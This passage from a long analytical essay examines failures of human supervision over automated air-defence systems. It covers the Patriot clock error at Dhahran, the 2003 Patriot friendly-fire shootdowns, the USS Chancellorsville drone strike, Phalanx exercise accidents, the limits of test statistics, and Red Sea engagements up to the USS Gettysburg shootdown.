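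Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and cleared the fault by resetting the clock to zero. A restart at any time in the previous 20 hours would have kept the gate close enough to track the Scud, but the crew did not know the system needed one.

The Army had known about the drift for two weeks, since Israeli data reached the Project Office on 11 February. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Project Office officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time, but they still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. They never used the data to work out how long a battery could run before it became useless.

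On 21 February, Army officials warned users that "very long run times" could shift the radar's range gate, but didn't define "very long". Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours when it missed the Scud, so it must have last been restarted by about the day of that warning. A message telling crews to restart every eight hours would probably have prevented the failure. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

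American satellites could detect the heat of Scud launches during the war, but GAO's report does not mention a warning for this missile. A warning would not have been enough, because it would have told the crew to expect a Scud but would not have moved the range gate. It might have left time for a restart, since a Scud covering 500 kilometres at the speed GAO gives would fly for about five minutes. But nobody would have switched off the defence as a missile approached unless they already knew about the fault.

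Alpha was one of six batteries protecting Dhahran's airfields and ports. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that none of the six fired and that 97 people were wounded. GAO does not explain why the other five did not fire.

The clock error left Patriot no chance of saving the barracks, but that chance may have been small even with a correct track. The Army first claimed 45 interceptions in 47 attempts, then lowered its estimate to 79 per cent over Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent over Israel, according to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003). Slate also cites a later GAO figure of 9 per cent and an Israeli one of 2 per cent. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long dispute over these numbers.

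### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it at 23:48 GMT, or 02:48 local time the next morning. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board, which had access to American witness statements.

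The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. Several safeguards had already failed by the time they launched in self-defence, as their orders allowed.

| Safeguard | How it failed |
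|---|---|
| Computer classification | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them |
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | Patriot's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not reply |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| Shared air picture | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
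| Return routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| The crew's judgement | Training taught crews to engage early and trust the system |

The crew's IFF check was weaker than it looked, because the computer had already counted the lack of a reply as one of its grounds for classifying the object as a missile.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Ground crew had tested the Mode 4 equipment before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the flight. There was a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but the crew could have followed it only if they had known about the fault. The board also considered the missing Mode 1 codes a contributory factor, but this is less convincing if the power supply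 had failed, because the Tornado may then have been unable to answer in any mode.

The missing communications equipment probably mattered more. The battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different events, such as the track's first appearance and the moment the crew had to commit. The difference affects how much blame the crew deserve, because a minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery about friendly traffic, while ten seconds would barely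 have been enough to read the display. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been a serious risk if the missile had been real.

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any missile was fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers in standby while leaving the rest of the system in automatic. The computer could still go through its engagement process, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

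Pilots knew about the danger. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his main concerns in his last e-mail home. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot him down near Karbala as he was returning to the ship in one of two F/A-18s.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports an official summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. The crew of one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre that coordinated the batteries. Staff there also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, the crew of a second battery, nearer the front, detected what they also took for a missile heading for them and the unit they were defending. The reports made all three crews more confident that they were seeing a missile, and the command centre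 ordered the launch of two missiles.

Other accounts disagree with this one about both the track and the decision to fire.

| Account | What the crews were tracking | The last human action before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command, in The Washington Post | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile | The command centre ordered two missiles fired |
| Hawley, 2017 | A false track caused by radar interference | The tactical director ordered launchers to ready |
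| CNA, 2019, in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile | An operator approved the computer's recommendation |

In Hawley's version, the tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3, uses its own radar to find its target as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile, and it found the F/A-18 instead.

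The standby order was meant to add human approval. If Hawley is right, it instead meant that a single action both prepared a launcher and released its missile. The firing key on an Aegis ship also keeps an automatic system from firing, but officers know that turning it permits a shot. The Patriot tactical director thought he was still one step away from permitting one.

CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that the operator approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him" (quoted by Brookings). This describes a conscious approval, while Hawley describes an accidental one. Central Command's summary is closer to CNA's account, but it is too short to settle which is right, and Hawley wrote 14 years after the event. In all three accounts, a person took the last step before launch, and nobody first established whether the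 missile was real.

The batteries may have agreed because the radar interference Hawley described misled both at once, which would make this a dependent failure. The command centre's label may also have reinforced the first battery's mistake. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter travelled with a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. This fits Central Command's account better, but both kinds of error could have occurred during the war.

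An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, and he argued that the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, which counts against his argument, but the public summary did not describe the violations. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

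### Two of eleven, or two in 41,000

How unreliable Patriot appears in 2003 depends on whether its attacks on friendly aircraft are compared with its total engagements or with the number of friendly flights. According to Hawley, American Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence department, counted about 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft during 30 days of war.

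| Question | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When an American Patriot unit fired, how often was the target friendly? | 2 of 11 engagements | 18% |
| How often did a friendly flight end in a Patriot shootdown? | 2 of about 41,000 sorties | About 1 in 20,500 |
| How many friendly flights were there for each enemy missile engaged? | 41,000 to 9 | About 4,600 to 1 |
| How many missiles threatening defended areas did Patriot units not engage? | 0 of 9 | 0% |

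The 18 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often Patriot misclassified aircraft, because it depends partly on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot units had engaged 98 missiles and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 2 per cent. The sample is also so small that a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for 2 out of 11 runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, even if each engagement counts as an independent trial. The figure also leaves out every occasion when a crew saw a false missile and held fire.

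The rate per sortie is a better measure of the danger to pilots, but it somewhat understates that danger. The 41,000 sorties include flights after 2 April, which were much safer because the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own after the second shootdown. If sorties were spread evenly over the 30 days, about 19,000 took place in the first two weeks, which gives roughly 1 shootdown per 10,000 sorties. Many of those aircraft never came within range of a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher.

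The board suggested a third denominator, the number of times a Patriot radar observed a friendly aircraft. With about 60 batteries and so many flights, that number could have been in the millions, so a failure rate of one in a million could produce two shootdowns. Threats were so rare that a large share of alarms could be false even if the system was very accurate.

The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews did not engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land. None of the attacking ballistic missiles harmed coalition forces. Patriot did very well as a missile defence in this war, although the board acknowledged that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight.

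### Hawley's explanation

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence. His team read the investigators' documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

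Hawley's 2007 report attributes the shootdowns mainly to decisions made long before 2003. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. After the apparent success of 1991, crews learned to trust the system "without question". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

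Training reinforced the problem. Investigators criticised it for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement, so a crew could perform every routine correctly and qualify for duty without learning how the computer produced its results. The Army's board called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The crews who were shown a false missile had practised firing quickly but had little practice in questioning a track.

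In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley concludes that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The phrase fits crews that approve whatever the computer recommends. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) uses a stricter standard for human control, which requires the decision to fire to come from conscious problem-solving and does not count pressing a button as evidence of control.

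The claim does not hold in consent mode, where an empty control station never fires but a crew that approves everything does. It also depends on the term "adequately trained", and Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what that means for people supervising this kind of automation. If every crew that misses an error counts as badly trained, the claim cannot be wrong. Testing it would require comparing crews with different training facing the same false tracks, and the two shootdowns do not provide that comparison. Laboratory experiments on complacency come closer to providing it.

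### Software, IFF or command?

Other explanations give the crews a smaller role. The British board thought the software's missile criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. That would have kept the Tornado from being labelled a missile, so the crew would not have had to make a judgement. The F/A-18 was shot down because of either another misclassification or interference, both of which are faults in the information the crew received. Better training might have helped the crews catch these faults, but it would not have removed them.

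IFF failure is the strongest alternative explanation for the Tornado shootdown. The board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The Defense Science Board judged that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" across the war and noted that the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises. Working IFF might not have saved the F/A-18, though. If Hawley's 2017 account is right, the crews were querying a track that matched no aircraft, so there was no transponder to reply.

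The two cases also differ in communications. The crew that shot down the Tornado was nearly cut off from other units, and the Defense Science Board warned that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The crews that shot down the F/A-18 were in contact with one another and passed the mistake along. Connecting more batteries therefore helps only if crews can tell whether a report is new evidence or a repeat of the same error.

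In a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Scott McCarthy analysed the Tornado case using a method that treats accidents as failures of control across a whole organisation. This suits the evidence better than choosing between human and machine error, because the Tornado would probably have survived if any one of several things had gone differently, including the IFF, the classification criteria or the Patriot crew's decision to fire at once. Hawley's model also traces the operators' mistakes to designers, trainers and commanders.

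The Defense Science Board likewise named three shortfalls: identification friend or foe (IFF), the shared air picture, and an operating philosophy that relied largely on automation. It accepted that automation suited the heavy missile attacks planners had expected, but the crews faced few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft.

CNA (2018) criticises the widespread belief that human control over the trigger is the solution to the risks of autonomous weapons. The shootdowns support that criticism. Even if a person had made every decision to fire, both aircraft could still have been lost, because that person would have relied on the same false label.

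The same trust in the system that led crews to fire at two friendly aircraft may also have helped them stop nine missiles with no casualties. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to handle each step, and that operators who distrust the automation can let a mass attack through. He argues that crews should know when the system is likely to be wrong, which is much harder to teach than general suspicion.

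### What the Army changed, and what lasted

The quickest and most restrictive change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force required its own controllers to authorise every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile hits. Patriot units did not fire again during the war, and Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles for them to engage, so the war did not show whether waiting for permission would let a missile through. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

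The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more control. Britain's planned changes included an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail.

Officials no longer thought that two people in a van could manage an engagement, so the Army rewrote much of Patriot's software and introduced a larger command post, loosely modelled on an Aegis ship's operations room. It put both through an operational test in 2006. Hawley's team warned beforehand that the test unit's crews had completed their training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost connections, were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded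 that the training standard did not prepare operators well enough for the new software. According to Hawley, the request to release the software took little account of these problems.

Poorly prepared crews can make a good system perform badly, so the result is stronger evidence that the Army had not fixed its training three years after the shootdowns than that the new equipment was poor.

By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions, and training included incidents like those of 2003. Instructors encouraged operators to question the computer's classifications and showed them how. But courses were not substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming experts. The Army had also kept testing new software, including a version that DOT&E records as under test from May 2012 to January 2013. Hawley reported that errors like those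 of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He gave no rate, so it is unclear whether they had become less common.

Brookings describes a later Army manual that requires crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles in manual mode "to reduce the risk of fratricide". For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, operators may choose either mode and typically use automatic. This rule would have given little protection in 2003, because the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18's track as a ballistic missile.

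## Live-fire exercises and a test ship with nobody aboard

Armed forces also test air defence in exercises where crews track or shoot at drones and towed targets. The organisers know what each target is and where it should go, and they record what happens, so exercises should give cleaner evidence than combat. They can still go wrong, as on 16 November 2013, when operators on shore lost control of a target drone off Point Mugu, California, and it hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville. The ship's Phalanx gun had signalled that it was time to fire, but nobody gave the order.

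### How the range lost control of the drone

The cruiser was going through trials to qualify its combat system, according to *Target Drone Crashes Into Navy Cruiser* (2013). On this run the crew were supposed to track the drone, not shoot it down. It was a BQM-74E, a jet-powered target about 4 metres long that could reach 515 knots at sea level. The control team at Point Mugu launched it straight at the ship to imitate a missile and then ordered it to turn away, as described in NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, but it kept going.

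*Document Investigation USS Chancellorsville Drone Strike* (USNI News, 2014) dates the Navy's investigation report to 28 March 2014. *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a critical post on the blog Navy Matters, quotes passages from the Navy's memos. Investigators found that someone had configured the drone control system incorrectly, which flooded its network with messages and made it unstable. The system also used a crowded part of the radio spectrum, where interference could make drones hard to control. Either problem could have stopped the command to turn from reaching the drone.

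The control team went ahead with the launch even though it knew the system had failed or behaved oddly several times that day, and it did not tell the ship. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, questioned whether the team should keep serving the fleet's ships. A radio call about the earlier faults would have taken almost no effort and given the captain a reason to have someone ready to fire the Phalanx.

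### The warnings

According to the memos quoted by Navy Matters, the drone struck at 13:14:00, and the test conductor took another 17 seconds to call "Rogue Drone". (NBC 7 San Diego blames people on the ship for not issuing this alert, but the timeline in the memos attributes the call to the test conductor.)

A call a few seconds earlier would have made no difference. At its top speed the drone covered 265 metres a second, so to give the crew 20 seconds, the conductor would have had to call when it was still 5.3 kilometres away, 37 seconds earlier than he or she did. The crew also relied on the control team both to turn the drone and to warn the ship if it did not turn. If the unstable control system also made it harder for the team to see what the drone was doing, the loss of both safeguards was a dependent failure.

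The ship's own Phalanx console showed the operator a warning, "recommend fire", which the gun gives in manual mode, when a person must consent before it fires. The operator called this out in the operations room but did not repeat it on the internal voice circuit. Under the ship's procedures, only the captain, the tactical action officer or the air warfare coordinator could authorise the gun to fire. The coordinator heard the call but did not act on it.

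A drone at top speed would have covered the last 2 nautical miles in 14 seconds and the last 2 kilometres, roughly the range at which a Phalanx opens fire, in less than 8 seconds. A crew waiting for the alert could have passed it on and fired within 14 seconds, but this crew had no plan to fire.

### Why the crew held fire

The crew had learned from earlier runs that a drone could seem to be approaching when it had turned away. When a radar loses an object, the computer usually keeps moving its track along the last known course for a while, in case the radar finds the object again. Operators call this coasting. The investigators noted that drones' tracks had coasted towards the ship on those earlier runs. A track that kept coming therefore looked normal. Earlier false alarms had made the warning to HMS Sheffield less convincing in much the same way.

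Navy Matters treats coasting as a delay built into the Aegis radar. A commenter who describes himself as a retired systems engineer with no Aegis experience disagrees. He argues that any tracking program has to estimate where an object has gone when contact is lost, and that designers tune the estimate for missiles, which do not normally turn back in the last seconds. His explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the misleading display when drones reversed course, and it does not imply that every Aegis track is late. The blogger's complaint about the display is still fair. He suggests showing a lost track as a growing circle of possible positions, which would have shown the crew that the object's position was no longer known.

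The "recommend fire" alert should have carried more weight than the Aegis track. The Phalanx has its own radar, so a coasting track on the ship's main displays could not by itself have set off the alert. The alert was separate evidence that something was still coming, though it would have been weaker evidence if drones on earlier runs had also come close enough to trigger it before turning.

According to a finding quoted in the same comments, the exercise script had no steps for firing the Phalanx at a drone and no procedure for checking whether the drone was still approaching after its planned turning point. Such a check would have been simple and would have come before the gun's alert.

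Investigators also recorded a widespread belief in the fleet that shooting down a BQM-74 within 2 nautical miles would shower the ship with damaging fragments, and they recommended an analysis to test this. Another reader points out that stray rounds might have hit a destroyer that was also on the range. Either concern could have made an officer hesitate while the drone still seemed likely to turn, although neither is known to have influenced the coordinator.

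Readers of the memos disagree about whether the crew had permission to fire. The blogger thinks the memos strongly suggest that they did. The investigating officer concluded that the captain had the obligation and the means to defend his ship, and Harris agreed. Harris wrote that nearly everyone involved had considered a hit extremely unlikely and had concentrated on collecting data, and that "this false confidence in the system" made them slower to recognize the problem and respond. Harris took administrative action against the captain, the tactical action officer, the anti-air warfare coordinator and the combat system coordinator. The captain kept his command, according to Claims Journal's *Human Error Partly to Blame for Naval Drone Crash* (2014).

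The drone made a hole about a metre wide and started a fire. Two sailors suffered minor burns, and the damage came to more than $30 million, much of it to a computer room with new servers. Navy Times' *Cruiser sailors awarded for heroism after drone strike* (2015) calls the strike the most serious accident with a target drone since 1983, when one hit the frigate USS Antrim and killed a civilian.

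The Phalanx would probably have fired at the drone in automatic mode. But it could also have fired at any drone that came close on a normal run, so the crew could not have used automatic mode for a tracking exercise. Manual mode was the sensible choice, but it meant that the ship's last defence needed officers' permission to fire. The officers were at their posts, unlike those of HMS Sheffield, but they did not expect the request.

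### Two exercises in which the gun hit the wrong target

The crew of the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired their Phalanx at a target drone off the US East Coast on 10 October 1989. By common accounts, the gun hit the drone, then fired again as the wreckage fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

The second burst seems to have been automatic. The Phalanx selects targets by their motion, and falling wreckage can still be moving fast and roughly towards the ship. Its criteria don't include what is behind the target, so people had to keep Iwo Jima out of the line of fire or block the gun from firing in that direction. That safeguard failed, and it failed again on USS Jarrett in 1991, when a Phalanx fired at chaff that had USS Missouri behind it.

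The crew had enabled the gun to fire, but it is unclear from common accounts whether anyone tried to stop it after the first hit. An operator would have had to react almost at once, because early versions of the gun fired up to 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 in the second it might take to press a button.

The second accident happened on 4 June 1996, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, during the multinational exercise RIMPAC. An American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri, whose crew were supposed to fire their Phalanx at the target but hit the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected and were picked up by the Yugiri, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilot Downed by Japan Amazed at Survival, Wife Says* (1996).

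A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem (The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996)), and the two countries stopped the ships from using live ammunition. Four months later, Japanese investigators blamed errors by the destroyer's gunnery officer and captain (The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996)). By common accounts, the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the aircraft had left the area the gun could cover.

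TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* explains that the drill was meant to test how quickly the ship could respond, which encouraged haste. The crew had to identify the aircraft first, then find the target behind it and open fire. The gun aimed and fired automatically, but it had locked on to the aircraft and could not tell a friendly aircraft from the target it was towing. The crew were supposed to make that distinction, but they failed to confirm what the gun was tracking before they let it fire.

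How hard that was depends on the length of the tow cable, and the sources differ enormously.

| Source | Distance from aircraft to target | Time between the two at 340 knots |
|---|---|---|
| A Japanese defence official, in The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996) | 100 yards | Half a second |
| Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, a user-edited database | 5.5 to 6 km | 31 to 34 seconds |

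The longer distance is more believable, even though its source is weaker. The Seattle Times says aircraft typically tow such targets as much as three miles behind them, and no pilot would willingly fly just 100 yards ahead of a target under fire. The longer distance also fits the investigators' verdict better, because the target would have followed the aircraft by half a minute and the crew only needed to wait. If the gap had been half a second, the people who planned the drill would have deserved most of the blame.

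Consent mode would not have helped on Yugiri, because the officer wanted the gun to fire and was wrong only about its target. The gun on Chancellorsville had the right target, but the officer did not respond. Both crews were at their stations and knew an exercise was under way.

### The Self Defense Test Ship

The US Navy can avoid risking a crew by using its Self Defense Test Ship, a retired destroyer that people on shore can steer and operate remotely. The current ship, the former USS Paul F. Foster, is based at Port Hueneme, close to the Point Mugu range. Engineers install the sensors, computers and weapons they want to test, often ones used on a different type of ship. By common accounts, a small crew takes the ship out to sea and leaves before the shooting starts. The ship then tows a barge as the aim point for incoming targets, so a target that gets through is less likely to wreck the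 ship.

The main benefit of a crewless test ship is realism at short range. Safety rules stop testers from flying fast targets into a ship with people on board, so the targets have to pass to one side or turn away. Testers therefore learn little about the last few miles, where close-in weapons operate. With a crewless ship, the target can keep coming, and the weapons can stay in automatic mode without the risk that a mistake will kill someone aboard.

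DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, used this argument in the mid-2010s to press the Navy to put Aegis and the new radar for its latest destroyers on a crewless ship. The Navy objected to the cost and preferred to combine tests on crewed ships with computer models. DOT&E had the stronger technical case, because a model can replace the missing tests only after someone has checked it against real engagements at the same distances, and crewed ships cannot safely carry those out.

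The public knows little about how well the systems perform. In 2019 the Navy announced that the combat system for the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford, installed on the test ship, had successfully engaged two targets that imitated anti-ship missiles. The announcement shows that the system could do this once, under conditions the testers chose. DOT&E's public reports describe tests and sometimes name weaknesses, but the office generally puts success rates in classified reports.

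People still supervise the weapons on a crewless ship. They choose the modes, load the settings, check the equipment and decide when to launch the target. During the run they watch from elsewhere and can intervene. In consent mode, somebody on shore has to approve the shot. In veto mode, the test shows whether the automation can complete an engagement without help after experts have prepared it. It does not show what the same equipment would do after months at sea with a worn part, or if nobody noticed that the gun was in standby. USS Stark's Phalanx did not fire, which could have happened even if the type had a perfect test record.

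### What a good score would prove

After an exercise, investigators know the target's true identity, its planned path and the number of attempts, which they rarely know after a battle. Test range staff can count every run, including runs in which the crew did nothing. They can also compare the ship's track with the drone's recorded position to see whether a coasting track misled the operators.

A small number of test runs supports only limited conclusions about reliability. A system that succeeds with probability p on each independent run has probability pⁿ of succeeding on all n runs. If every run succeeds, the lowest success rate that the results do not rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the p for which pⁿ is 5 per cent.

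| Runs, all successful | Lowest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Four perfect runs are therefore compatible with a system that fails about half the time. Each live run uses up missiles, targets and time on the range, so testers seldom complete close to 59 runs under the same conditions. They can combine results from different kinds of run, but success against a slow drone flying straight is weak evidence that the system can stop a fast, weaving missile.

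Targets are becoming more realistic. According to the U.S. Department of War, the BQM-177A drone has replaced the BQM-74 and carries equipment that imitates subsonic cruise missiles and their electronic warfare. In a demonstration of a capability still in development, an artificial intelligence system flew one of these drones over the Point Mugu range and chose its manoeuvres without a remote operator. Crews could not learn such a target's path in advance, so the test would be harder and more useful. But the range would need a dependable way to stop the drone, and the crew would need to know when to stop assuming it would turn away.

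Even with better targets, exercises can mislead because crews expect the targets. Sailors who are told to shoot at a target they expect probably react faster than they would in combat, as in the shore simulator that Scharre watched. The Chancellorsville accident shows that expectations can also slow a crew down. Its crew expected the drone not to hit them, and they might have reacted faster in wartime to an unexplained object flying at the ship. The same caution applies to strike groups' training before a deployment.

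A navy could measure the effect of surprise by feeding simulated missiles into a ship's displays at unannounced times, with the weapons locked so they cannot fire. Over a year, this could produce hundreds of trials across many ships at little cost, and show how often and how quickly someone responds. It would test only the supervisors, not the missiles, and it would need careful limits because a crew used to simulated attacks may mistake a real one for a drill.

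## The Red Sea and the Gulf, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began firing missiles and drones at Israel, and soon afterwards at ships in the Red Sea. American warships spent more than a year shooting these weapons down, and by common accounts none hit an American warship, although the Houthis claimed several hits. The Navy's most serious air-defence error of the campaign came on 22 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to their carrier and shot one down.

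### Why the record gives no success rate

The Houthis tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times after October 2023, according to a chart in the Navy's investigation of USS Gettysburg's shootdown of an F/A-18, which Air Force Times reported. A Navy officer quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said that more than 30 American surface warships had fought there. This fighting provides far more evidence than HMS Gloucester's single interception in 1991.

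The defences' success rate cannot be calculated from public data, because there is no public count of the weapons that would have hit if nobody had stopped them. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) said that Western-led coalitions had intercepted some of the missiles and drones, while others had failed to reach their targets. Weapons that failed on their own are not evidence that the defences worked. It is also unclear whether the chart counts a salvo of five drones as one attempt or five.

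These gaps matter even if no weapon got through. The table shows the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, if there had been exactly 200 attacks, all independent of one another.

| Share of attacks that would have hit an undefended ship | Real threats | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 1.5% |
| Half | 100 | 3% |
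| A quarter | 50 | 6% |
| One in ten | 20 | 14% |

Even the last row describes a good defence. But the attacks were not independent, and they ranged from slow drones to ballistic missiles, so a single rate would hide large differences.

The Navy reportedly said in January 2025 that its ships had fired about 220 missiles and 160 rounds from their main guns in the campaign. These figures do not show how many targets the ships destroyed, because crews often fire two missiles at one target and a gun may need several rounds to destroy a drone. Fighters from the carriers also shot down some of the drones and missiles, which makes it harder to say what the ships achieved by themselves.

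The Red Sea crews also expected to be attacked. They had trained for the Houthis' weapons and knew roughly where an attack would come from. The watch on USS Stark, by contrast, had an hour's notice of one aircraft and still did not expect it to fire. The Red Sea record is therefore good evidence of how automated air defence performs under alert supervisors, but it offers very little evidence of how it performs when the supervisor is absent.

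Alert crews still had little time. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American naval forces in the region, reportedly said in early 2024 that a crew had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at a ballistic missile. The Navy has not published how often captains let Aegis fire by itself (veto mode) and how often a person approved the shot (consent mode), so outsiders cannot tell how much of the success came from each mode.

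### USS Gravely's last line of defence

The closest reported call was on 30 January 2024, when the Houthis fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. The official statement said only that the destroyer USS Gravely had shot it down. By common accounts, unnamed officials then told reporters that the missile had come within about a mile of the ship before the Phalanx gun destroyed it, the first time the gun had done so in this campaign.

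The officials did not say which mode the gun was in, but it was probably in automatic mode. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers a mile in five or six seconds, so manual mode would have left a person almost no time to see the "recommend fire" signal and respond. If Gravely's crew had left it in standby, as Stark's crew did, the gun would probably have been useless.

The gun's interception was a success, but it may have followed a failure. A destroyer's longer-range missiles should engage a threat well before it is a mile away. Either those missiles missed or the crew didn't fire them in time, and it is unclear from public accounts which happened. A tally of weapons shot down would count this engagement the same as one that ended 20 miles from the ship.

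This single interception, like Gloucester's in 1991, is weak evidence of reliability. It shows that a Phalanx can stop a real anti-ship missile in combat, which the Stark and Jarrett cases could not show.

### The night of the Gettysburg shootdown

Gettysburg was the air-defence commander for the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, so its crew were responsible for protecting all the group's ships. The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025, together with three others on accidents during the same deployment (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). The Gettysburg report has 152 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

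The table follows the Air Force Times account, which uses Zulu time, the military name for Coordinated Universal Time. Local time in the Red Sea was three hours ahead.

| Zulu time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches aircraft to strike Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data link between the ships and aircraft, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike aircraft to defend the ships |
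| Shortly before 23:25 | The cruiser's radar returns to full coverage after a helicopter landing |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two F/A-18s; the first crew eject before the missile hits, and the second missile misses |
| 23:25 | A lawyer on the strike group's staff notices friendly symbols on a supposed missile, and a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until about 23:30 | The officer in charge of the strike group's watch gives no order to cease fire |

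The first launch was therefore at 02:25 local time on 22 December. Press accounts differ. TWZ puts the event shortly before 2 a.m., while a Navy official's early estimate, reported in The Aviationist's *Let’s Examine the Pilots’ Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024), was around 3 a.m. The investigation's time is more trustworthy because it is part of a minute-by-minute sequence.

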